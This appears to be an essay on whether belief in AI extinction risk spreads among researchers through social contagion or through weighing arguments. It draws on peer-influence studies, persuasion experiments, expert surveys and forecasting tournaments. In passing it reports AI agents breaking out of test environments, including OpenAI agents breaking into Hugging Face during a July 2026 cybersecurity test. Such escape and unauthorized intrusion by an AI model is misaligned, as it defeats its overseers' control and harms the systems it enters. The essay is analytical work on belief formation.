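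With AI risk, the equivalent of Lederle's advertising is common exposure to new models, best-selling books or news of a break-out. Worried researchers and alarming events have both become more common since 2022, so a study that measured only how many worried friends people had would attribute the effect of the events to the friends. Van den Bulte and Lilien illustrate common exposure by quoting Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

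Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, had enough information about people to estimate how much apparent contagion was homophily. They followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger after the company launched a mobile service, Yahoo! Go, in July 2007. In the first two-week comparison, people with at least one friend who had adopted the service were about nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users without one. Aral and colleagues then matched each of these people with a user who had no adopting friend but had been equally likely to have one, judging by 46 characteristics such as location, type of phone and web pages viewed. The ratio fell from nine to about three.

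Over the whole period, influence could account for at most 49.8% of adoptions by people with adopting friends. The true share may be lower because, as Shalizi and Thomas note, friends may also have been alike in ways the 46 characteristics did not cover.

Even when friends adopted Yahoo! Go at nearly the same time, similarity was part of the reason. Friends were two to six times as likely to adopt it within two days of each other as they would have been if the adoption dates were shuffled. But friends who adopted on the same day were also unusually alike, and a comparison that ignored this exaggerated the role of influence in same-day adoption by about 200%. Similarity was greatest among the earliest adopters. The first people to worry about AI were probably also unusually similar. If so, judging influence only from who knew whom would exaggerate it most for the years when the belief took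 hold.

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) tests statistical adjustments for estimating peer influence against a large randomized experiment on how information spreads on Facebook. Simple comparisons overstated the influence of friends by 320%. Adjusting for demographic variables hardly helped, but adjusting for closely related past behavior removed 91% of the error. Researchers surveying people about AI risk should therefore give less weight to respondents' age and sex than to their views on related questions before they met anyone worried about AI, such as how soon human-level AI would arrive or whether other extinction risks were worth taking seriously.

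### Assigned contacts, later contacts and diffusion analysis

If people are assigned contacts at random, their traits can't affect whom they meet. Aral and colleagues mention studies of Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates this way. A summer school in machine learning could do the same, asking students for their opinions on AI risk before they arrived and again a year later. If 30% of the unworried students with a worried roommate had become worried, compared with 20% of the other unworried students, worried roommates would have changed the minds of about one in ten of the unworried students they lived with. The analysis should use what the roommate believed before arriving, because people who share a room also hear the same lectures and news.

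When researchers can't assign contacts, they can compare the people someone knew before forming a belief with people they met only afterwards. Shalizi and Thomas credit Felix Elwert and Christakis with the idea of finding a third person who is just as similar but can't have had any influence. Suppose Tom, who became worried about AI risk in 2021, met Maya in 2018 and Priya in 2023. If Maya's and Priya's opinions in 2019 predict Tom's belief in 2021 equally well, similarity explains the agreement. If Maya's opinion is a much better predictor, she probably influenced him.

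The comparison works only if Priya resembles Tom for the same reasons Maya does, apart from any influence Maya had on him. Once Tom was worried, he may have looked for friends who were worried too, and someone he met at a conference on AI risk would probably agree with him anyway. Comparing Maya with someone he met that way would hide any influence Maya had. A colleague whom a manager assigned to his team would be a fairer choice, provided Tom hadn't already been reading her blog for years.

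Biologists who study how animals learn have a similar problem. Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, explain that if the number of animals with a new habit followed an S-shaped curve over time, with a slow start, a steep rise and a leveling off, researchers used to take this as a sign that the animals were learning from one another. Biologists now broadly agree that the curve's shape is unreliable evidence, since other processes can produce it. Similarly, a sudden rise in the number of worried AI researchers wouldn't by itself be evidence of contagion.

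Network-based diffusion analysis instead tests whether a habit spreads along social ties. In its simplest form, the rate at which an individual picks up the habit is

rate = baseline × (1 + s × total strength of ties to those who already have it)

If s is 0, ties make no difference. The analyst looks for the value of s that makes the observed order of learners most probable. Suppose ten researchers are not yet worried, and two of them have one worried friend each. If ties don't matter, the chance that one of these two will be the next to become worried is 2 in 10. If s is 4 and each tie has a strength of 1, the two have a weight of 5 each and the other eight have a weight of 1 each, so the chance is 10 in 18, or 56%. If one of the two is next, the likelihood ratio in favor of influence is 2.8. Five such observations in a row, with the same numbers, would bring it to about 165.

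With this method, biologists traced the spread of a feeding technique among humpback whales, in which they smack the water with their tails to herd fish. Over 26 years it spread from one or two whales to 241 of 653 known individuals, passing between whales that associated with each other. The study *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food* mapped which of 322 birds spent time together before and after an experiment with an unfamiliar food. It estimated that social learning accounted for 99.9% of the cases in which a bird learned to eat the food.

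Similarity between companions could bias this method too, but parrots are unlikely to choose companions for their openness to one particular food. The same result would be much less convincing in people, who do choose friends and employers because of a shared interest in AI risk.

An experiment with wild great tits avoided the problem. Researchers caught a few birds, trained them to open a feeder by pushing either its blue side to the right or its pink side to the left, and released them where they were caught. Each technique spread through the population that had received it. Because the researchers chose which technique each population got, similarity between birds couldn't explain why the populations used different ones.

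A university could run a similar experiment on AI risk. It would randomly assign each student reading group one of two essays, one about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and the other about people who use AI to seize power. A year later, researchers would ask friends of the members, who had read neither essay, what worried them about AI. If the friends' answers matched the essay that the member they knew had read, the worry must have spread through contact. The friends might still have weighed the argument carefully when they heard it, so the researchers would also have to check how well the friends understood it.

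### Amodei, Hinton and Bengio

Nobody seems to have run a study of this kind on AI risk, so the evidence about timing consists mainly of individual histories.

According to Alexander, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed when Dario Amodei debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety, and he wondered how to get rival organizations to cooperate once they saw how powerful AI was.

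Amodei can't have adopted the belief in 2013 to raise the value of Anthropic, which he helped found eight years later. The date is strong evidence against a commercial origin, although he could still be emphasizing the risk today partly because it suits the company. But the date isn't evidence against social influence, because in the recorded debate he was talking with people who were worried about AI. The participants were discussing strategy, so Amodei probably took the problem seriously before the conversation began. He may have got his worry from Yudkowsky's writings or from a friend, or he may have sought these people out because he was already worried. To find out, one would need something he wrote before he first came across these people.

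Geoffrey Hinton told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in May 2024 that he became acutely aware of the existential threat from AI at the beginning of 2023 (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, 2024). He had been trying to work out how computers more like the brain could run language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts, and became convinced that digital systems have an advantage the brain can never have, because many identical copies of a model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he says that he had believed in the superiority of the brain for about fifty years and "suddenly decided I was wrong". He told the Spectator journalist Ben Lazarus that he had previously "kind of ignored" the existential threat, and that he was shocked when a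 Google model could explain why a joke was funny.

Hinton is also specific about whom he talked to. Around March 2023 he began talking to other people who were scared, and he names Roger Grosse, a fellow computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was working for Anthropic by the end of that year. They encouraged him to go public. By his own account, then, his colleagues influenced his decision to speak, a couple of months after his research had changed his mind. (Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton was still at Google when he became worried.)

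People don't always know what influenced them, and a scientist may remember his own insight better than a remark over lunch. Hinton's account has at least stayed the same. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton made the argument about copies in a talk in May 2023, within months of changing his mind.

That argument explains only why AI might soon surpass people. To explain why this would be dangerous, Hinton said in the same talk that AI systems would seek more control because control helps with other goals. Others had published this idea, called instrumental convergence, years earlier. He may have thought of it himself, but he could easily have heard it from people around him. At a talk covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he named Grosse, another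 Toronto colleague and his former student Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, as people working on AI safety.

Bengio's history is more informative, because he knew the argument years before he accepted its conclusion. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says that he read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it came out. He understood Russell's case that we could lose control of superhuman AI, but he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and carried on with his work. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. He then saw clear progress in GPT-4 on the deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew over the winter and spring of 2023. He signed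 an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes the beginning a little differently, saying that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction as soon as he encountered ChatGPT. Such differences are a good reason to prefer documents written at the time to later recollections.

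Bengio doesn't say that any one person persuaded him. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he had been hearing arguments from many different people, had been interested in the topic for about a decade, and would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. In his essay on changing his mind, he thanks 15 people, including the AI safety researcher David Krueger, and credits Hinton with clearly explaining why AI that reached human level would soon surpass it. Bengio passes on both Hinton's conclusion and the reasons for it.

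Bengio had been exposed to worried people and their arguments by around 2019, but he became worried only in 2023, when new models undermined the premise that had reassured him. This timing is more likely if he was weighing arguments than if he was copying. But some people copy only once enough of their peers agree, and several prominent colleagues also became alarmed in 2023.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds within months of each other. One may have influenced the other, but both were also watching the same language models improve, which could explain the timing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, watched the models too and says he isn't worried. Hinton told Thompson that a main difference between him and LeCun is that LeCun thinks these systems are much less intelligent. LeCun's disagreement doesn't disprove contagion, which needn't reach everyone, and he runs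 an AI company himself. But people who reason about a shared argument often disagree about one of its premises, as Hinton and LeCun do.

### The posts of September 2026

After Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X, seven more insiders posted within 22 hours. At least four of them, Hubinger, Marks, Thomas and Turner, are very unlikely to have first become worried about AI by reading Coxon's thread or the replies that followed, because all four had already worked on AI safety.

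The thread much more likely made them willing to say what they already thought. Suppose five researchers are equally worried but differ in how many others must speak before they will. The first will speak before anyone else has, the second needs one person to go first, and so on up to the fifth, who waits for four. All five post if the first one does, and nobody posts if she keeps quiet. If they all post, an outsider would think fear had spread through the group in an evening, even though none of the five had become more afraid.

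CNN's reporting, as relayed by Slashdot, fits this explanation. Dozens of Coxon's colleagues in the industry publicly supported him. Staff told CNN that as AI gets better at improving itself, companies will be able to replace many of them, and they will lose their bargaining power. They therefore all had a reason to speak up soon, whether or not they had influenced one another.

Events could also have frightened many people separately. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. If the break-in changed people's minds, worry should have risen from July at all the companies, even among researchers who didn't know any of the people who later posted. The staff letter of late July is consistent with this. But the break-in can't explain why seven people posted within a day of one another in September. The most plausible account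 is that many insiders had been worried for years, the events of the summer worried more of them and made their concern more urgent, and Coxon's thread determined the day they spoke.

Aidan Clark fits this account less well, because his doubts were new and he voiced them before Coxon posted. But the essay by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist at Clark's company, had come out two days earlier. Clark may have found the essay convincing or deferred to Pachocki. Both may also have been reacting to the same incidents and unreleased models.

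A researcher could test these explanations by finding the earliest dated sign of worry from each of the dozens of people who supported Coxon. If nearly all of them had signed a letter, written a post or taken a job in AI safety before September, the posts spread among people who were already worried. If many had been dismissive in August, the researcher would then check whether they knew Coxon and what reasons they gave. New believers are more likely to be among the thread's many readers than among the insiders who answered it.

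### The data set that would settle the question

The tetracycline study from the 1950s is still a good model for the data that researchers would need. It had 228 doctors name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought, and the prescription records supplied dates that didn't depend on anyone's memory. For AI risk, researchers could recruit several hundred people before most of them had met many believers, such as students starting doctorates in machine learning. Twice a year, they would ask each student for:

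- the probability of the same precisely worded disaster by the same date
- the people with whom they discuss AI, and how and when they met them
- what they have read about AI risk, and which unreleased models they have used
- their views on related questions, such as when human-level AI will arrive
- the argument they find most convincing, and its weakest step

The people whom students name would also have to answer the questions, since a student may be wrong about what a friend believes. Some students would have to be assigned offices or project partners at random, to separate influence from homophily (the tendency to befriend similar people). Incidents during the study would help to identify common exposure, because news of a break-out reaches students whether or not they have worried friends. Students who had copied the belief would struggle to identify the weakest step in the argument,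 or would repeat a friend's answer.

No published survey of AI researchers seems to have collected such data. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave instead of following the same people from year to year. It could easily ask respondents when they first took the risk seriously and whom they knew at the time, though the answers would depend on memory. A panel started now would also be too late to record how people who were worried before 2023 formed their beliefs, which most need explaining. Researchers have to study those people through old e-mails, blog comments and records such as that of the 2013 debate.

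## Whether believers respond to the quality of arguments

Of the four traces, whether believers respond to the quality of arguments comes closest to distinguishing copying from reasoning. Shared wording, similar figures and dates of contact can show that something passed from one person to another, but not whether the recipient weighed it. Old e-mails, for example, may show when someone became worried about AI, but they rarely show whether a bad argument would have worried that person just as much. To find out, researchers have to change the quality of the reasons and see whether the belief changes too.

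An AI company could give half of its new engineers a careful essay on AI risk and the other half a version in which the third step doesn't follow from the second. If both essays worry the same number of people, hardly anyone can have paid attention to the third step. If the careful essay worries many more, the engineers are responding to the quality of the argument. Similarly, Alvin Goldman gives weight to a second believer only if she would have been less likely to agree if the first had been wrong.

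An experiment today can't show how somebody came to a belief in 2015. A person who copied it as a student may have studied the arguments since, and a person who reasoned carefully back then may have stopped considering new arguments. But an outsider deciding how much weight to give a researcher's agreement should care more about whether the researcher would notice a flaw in the arguments now than about how the researcher first came to agree.

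### Varying the argument and the source separately

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) ran the standard experiment, reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording that recommended a comprehensive exam for all seniors before graduation. They told half the students that the recording was based on a report by a national commission led by a Princeton professor, and the other half that a class at a local high school had written the report.

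Students also heard either a strong or a weak set of arguments. The strong set used statistics, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak set relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both sets contained eight arguments and took the same amount of time, so students couldn't judge by quantity. Half of the students heard that the exam might start the following year, and half that it might start in ten years, when it could no longer affect them.

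The scores show how much each group agreed with the proposal, in standard deviations above or below the average:

| Source and arguments | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, strong | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Commission, weak | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| School class, strong | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| School class, weak | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Average gain from strong arguments | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Average gain from the commission's name | 0.12 | 0.71 |

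Students who might have to sit the exam judged the proposal mainly by its arguments and almost ignored its source, while students who were safe because the exam was ten years away did the reverse. So similar people can look like reasoners or copiers depending on what they have at stake. Someone who reads a headline about extinction is probably more like the students who were safe. AI researchers may look harder at the arguments, because their careers are at stake, and their lives too if they are right about the danger. But the result may not carry over to them, because the students had no earlier opinion to defend and no worried colleagues to get along with.

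Arguments and prestige are also harder to separate outside a laboratory, because people can gain prestige by arguing well. Students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after hearing strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The quality of the arguments affected this rating more than the commission's name did. A researcher may defer to a senior colleague because that colleague has argued well for years. She would then be like Coady's neighbors, who can't forecast the weather but know a good forecaster.

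The way the experiment defined strong arguments is a serious weakness for studying AI risk. Petty and colleagues called an argument strong if students in a pretest had mostly favorable thoughts about it, and weak if they mostly thought of objections. This measures whether an argument is convincing, not whether it is good. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) therefore looked at Petty and Cacioppo's material by normative standards as well as by its effect. If worried researchers chose the strong arguments for an experiment on AI risk, they would choose the ones that had convinced them, and then find that worried people respond to strong arguments.

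### The two patterns in numbers

Suppose 400 people who are not worried about AI each read a passage arguing that it could cause human extinction. A hundred of them get each combination of argument and author, and these (invented) numbers become worried:

| | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| Famous AI researcher as author | 44 | 36 |
| Unknown student as author | 14 | 6 |

On average, the strong argument worries 29 readers in a hundred and the weak one 21, a difference of 8. An argument under the famous researcher's name worries 40 on average, and one under the student's name 10, a difference of 30. These readers respond mostly to the name. If the weak argument under the researcher's name worried 14 readers instead of 36, and the strong argument under the student's name worried 36 instead of 14, the argument would make a difference of 30 and the name only 8. We would then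 conclude that readers respond mostly to the argument.

The top row gives a rough version of Goldman's ratio. People who read the famous researcher are about 1.2 times as likely to accept a strong argument as a weak one (44 ÷ 36). After the trade, they would be about 3.1 times as likely (44 ÷ 14). If true claims tend to have better arguments than false ones, agreement from the people in the second example should be much stronger evidence that a claim is true.

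All four numbers might also be close to zero. Then neither the argument nor the name swayed anyone, and the table can't show whether these people are stubborn, had already heard the arguments, or reject something that both arguments assume. Nearly all the evidence on AI risk has this problem.

### Facts and messengers

Recent experiments on conspiracy theories have also varied the reasons and the messenger. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system discussed a conspiracy theory with each participant under one of several sets of instructions. When it gave facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points on average, more than half a standard deviation. Psychologists had long assumed that people who believe such theories are almost impervious to evidence. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference, and neither did warning participants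 that it would try to change their minds. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. Belief in conspiracy theories also fell among those who thought they were talking to a person, so the effect can't depend on special trust in machines.

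These results are a reason not to assume that arguments have no effect on a belief with a strong social following. They don't show that people can tell a good argument from a bad one, because a made-up statistic might have worked as well as a real one. Testing that would require adding a condition in which the AI gives accurate but irrelevant facts. Claims about extinction are also harder to check than claims about, say, a faked moon landing.

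### Field's survey

Nobody seems to have run Petty and Cacioppo's experiment on people who believe in AI risk. The closest study is a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They said how well they knew certain concepts, rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage, and rated the statements again.

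The opinions formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The safety researchers leaned towards the second view. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.6 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

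In Field's best-known result, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. (His detailed results give 77%.) That statement is mild, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. The two figures add up to at least 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

His detailed results also show that only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though his summary gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Many experts who think researchers should be concerned therefore don't know one of the main arguments for concern by name.

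This may not be evidence of copying, although a skeptic could take it that way. Only 21% knew the term well, but 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, as the concept predicts. Some of those who agreed without knowing the term well may have worked out the idea or read about it under another name, while others may have got it from films. To tell these groups apart, Field would have had to ask why they expected such drives.

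People who were familiar with the arguments tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the concept of scalable oversight (supervising AI that outperforms us), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. We would expect the opposite if the worried had simply picked up a mood from others and the unworried had studied the arguments. The link is weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

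Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the skepticism. Skepticism could just as plausibly explain the unfamiliarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the subject silly will avoid it. Most of the safety researchers also came through a fellowship in AI safety, where they would have learned the vocabulary even if they never questioned the conclusion.

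In Field's experiment, survey software randomly assigned each person one of four readings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on misaligned goals, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and even Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the news article.

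This doesn't show that experts ignore arguments, because only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each. Their answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19, so two groups' average final answers would have to differ by about 0.7 on a five-point scale for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Few people change their minds that much in five minutes. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading would detect somewhat smaller changes, but probably not the effect of a better argument.

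The readings also differed in author, style and subject, so even a large effect would have been hard to interpret. The written comments are more informative about how people read. One respondent complained that one author had extrapolated "naively from a graph", and pointed out that by the same logic transistors would end up smaller than physics allows. Whether or not the objection is right, it shows that the respondent was judging the argument.

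### Which texts researchers like

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns gave eight introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers chosen at random from authors at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how AI systems change as they grow came first. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard ranked near the bottom, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on the multi-step argument from his report came last. The researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers, preferred empirical evidence, and disliked philosophy and speculation.

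The readers may have preferred Steinhardt's essays to Carlsmith's because Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher and Carlsmith is a philosopher. Those essays also hardly mention extinction, as several people pointed out when Gates and Burns published the results, and a text can get high ratings by saying little that anyone would dispute. Everyone read the texts in the same order and knew who had written them, so we can't tell from the ratings whether readers were responding to the author, the argument or the conclusion.

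In the online discussion, one commenter proposed the change that would help, which was to swap the names so that Cotra's essay appeared to be by well-known machine-learning researchers. Vael Gates agreed that status seemed important, but replied that they probably wouldn't have the time, money or access to researchers to test it.

Gates had earlier presented standard arguments for AI risk to 97 AI researchers in one-to-one interviews. Five or six months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. So arguments can influence researchers outside the community worried about AI risk, at least by their own account. But all of them heard the arguments from a friendly person who took the danger seriously, and none heard a deliberately weak version, so the interviews can't show how much the quality of the arguments mattered.

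AI Impacts has put a single argument to far more people in its surveys. It showed respondents a passage in which Russell argues that a machine could be very good at making decisions and still do great harm if the goal we gave it leaves out something we care about. In 2022 and 2023, more than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. The researchers who took part in those surveys still gave a median probability of extinction of only 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People can accept that an argument identifies a serious problem and still think it will probably be solved.

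The AI Impacts survey question shows that many researchers endorse the argument when they see it. It doesn't show whether they respond to the argument's quality, because everyone saw the same passage with Russell's name on it. In its next survey, AI Impacts could remove his name for a random half of the sample and give a random half of each group a version with a flawed step. This would repeat Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with hundreds of experts in each of the four groups, and would add only one page to the questionnaire.

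### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before and afterwards, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, could match the answers of 89 people. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

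| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

We would expect this if people responded to arguments. Hearing an argument should make a newcomer more worried, but it shouldn't keep adding to the worry of somebody who has already weighed it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates didn't stay the same merely because they were already too high to rise.

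We would also expect this result if newcomers deferred to a confident speaker. People who know least about a subject have the most reason to defer to someone who has written a book on it, and some may have felt that a higher number was the polite answer. The audience heard one speaker make one case, with no weaker version for comparison and no control group, and people reported their familiarity only after the talk. Greg Kestin, who moderated, raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. He and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate these counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates.

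The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, based on 29 people raising their estimate and 6 lowering it. This ratio compares a real tendency to raise estimates with an equal chance of raising or lowering them. It is strong evidence that the evening changed people's minds, but the likelihood ratio between copying and reasoning could still be close to 1.

### Months of debate

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that large disagreements remained after months of argument, with "minimal convergence of beliefs" among the participants.

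In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists in relevant fields, and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, wrote, held video calls and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. According to the Institute's 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants didn't credit the debate for their changes.

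The skeptics hardly moved in percentage points, but that is a poor measure of change for people who start so low. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 should take a worried person from 25% to 50% but a skeptic only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Odds are a fairer measure, and by that measure the worried group also moved slightly more. Their odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter, while the skeptics' rose by about a fifth. The two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end. Some of this narrowing may not be due to persuasion, because the organizers picked people for their extreme views, and extreme answers tend to be a little less extreme when people are asked again.

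If believers had copied their views and skeptics had reasoned their way to theirs, arguments should have moved the believers less. The study didn't find that difference, but with only 11 people on each side, it can't support the opposite claim either. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the believers who took part, so those believers may have been unusually good at discussing the subject.

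Such stubbornness isn't unusual in science. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Why people fail to move

Dogmatism is one possible explanation. A dogmatic person would have trouble describing the other side's case and couldn't name any finding that would change their mind. The Institute found that both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. However, a reader of its report noticed that the skeptics' summary of the worried position left out the worried group's first point, which was that human survival requires many things to go right.

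Both groups also named questions whose answers would shift their views. The skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without such abilities appearing. But the best of these questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030, so most of the disagreement concerned something else.

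A more innocent explanation is that the worried participants had probably known the main arguments for years, like the self-described experts at Harvard. Someone who weighed an argument in 2016 learns nothing new from hearing it again in 2023 and shouldn't change their view. This explanation fits the superforecasters less well, since some of them must have learned a good deal in 80 hours, but they too might have already met the main arguments in the tournament.

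There is better evidence that the two groups had different background assumptions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. If we extend the period to a thousand years and count other very bad outcomes besides extinction, the gap in their risk estimates almost disappears, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics.

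A person can be fully sensitive to the quality of arguments within such a framework and still reject every argument from outside it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the positions of well-known people in the AI debate into their premises. It finds that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's position includes the premise that claims without testable hypotheses are speculation, not science. Anyone who holds this premise will dismiss a careful four-step argument for extinction as quickly as a sloppy one. In Petty and Cacioppo's table, they would look like someone who can't tell a good argument from a bad one, when they actually rejected both for lacking testable hypotheses.

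The Institute also found a sign of deference in both groups. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could be copying, or it could be a sensible guess that like-minded people who changed their minds had learned something worth knowing.

Events since then make a better test possible. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The specialists had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI models later achieved on three benchmarks, while the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI agents have also broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. If the Institute went back to the same 22 people, skeptics who had said they would respond to demonstrations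 should now be more worried than they were in 2023. If they weren't, they would need to explain why, as would believers who had promised to worry less if nothing happened but stayed just as worried.

Panels of experts could test more directly whether people respond to arguments or conform to the majority. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds. After each round, the experts could see one another's anonymous responses and revise their own. By the end, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Anonymity removes the influence of famous names, but experts who saw both the ratings and the reasons could still have followed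 the majority rather than the arguments. A future panel could show half of its members only the ratings and the other half only the reasons. If the first half converged as much as the second, argument would explain little of the agreement.

### When people look harder for one kind of argument

Even people who pass every test of argument sensitivity could share a mistake. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who takes AI risk seriously but distrusts estimates as high as 80%, points out that arguments don't reach us at random. People who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to spend their careers looking for arguments that it will, and to share the best ones. Nobody has put the same effort into finding arguments that it won't. A newcomer who weighs every argument she hears perfectly will still end up too worried, because she hasn't heard the counterarguments that a similar effort would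 have found.

Suppose there are 20 good arguments about the danger, ten for it and ten against. Each argument for the danger multiplies a reader's odds by 1.5, and each argument against divides them by 1.5. A reader who starts at 10% and hears all 20 should stay at 10%. If the community has found only eight of the arguments for and three of those against, five arguments for the danger are left uncancelled. Her odds then rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which takes her to 46%. A thousand equally careful readers who ignored famous names, rejected weak arguments and never copied anyone would also arrive at 46%, so their errors would be perfectly correlated.

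In a small example of such selection, one commenter on Gates and Burns's study saw which texts researchers had liked and planned to recommend the two favorites from then on. Another was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments for how convincing they are. Any group that wants to persuade people is tempted to choose arguments this way, including companies that would like the public to worry less.

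Sempere's critics reply that many people look for reasons not to worry, although much of that effort goes into quick rebuttals and newspaper columns. They also say that the field is old enough for the important arguments on both sides to be known, and that the thousandth argument matters much less than the tenth. That last point is fair if people found the strongest arguments first. But someone who has only discussed the subject with worried friends can't easily tell whether few counterarguments exist or whether nobody around her has looked for them.

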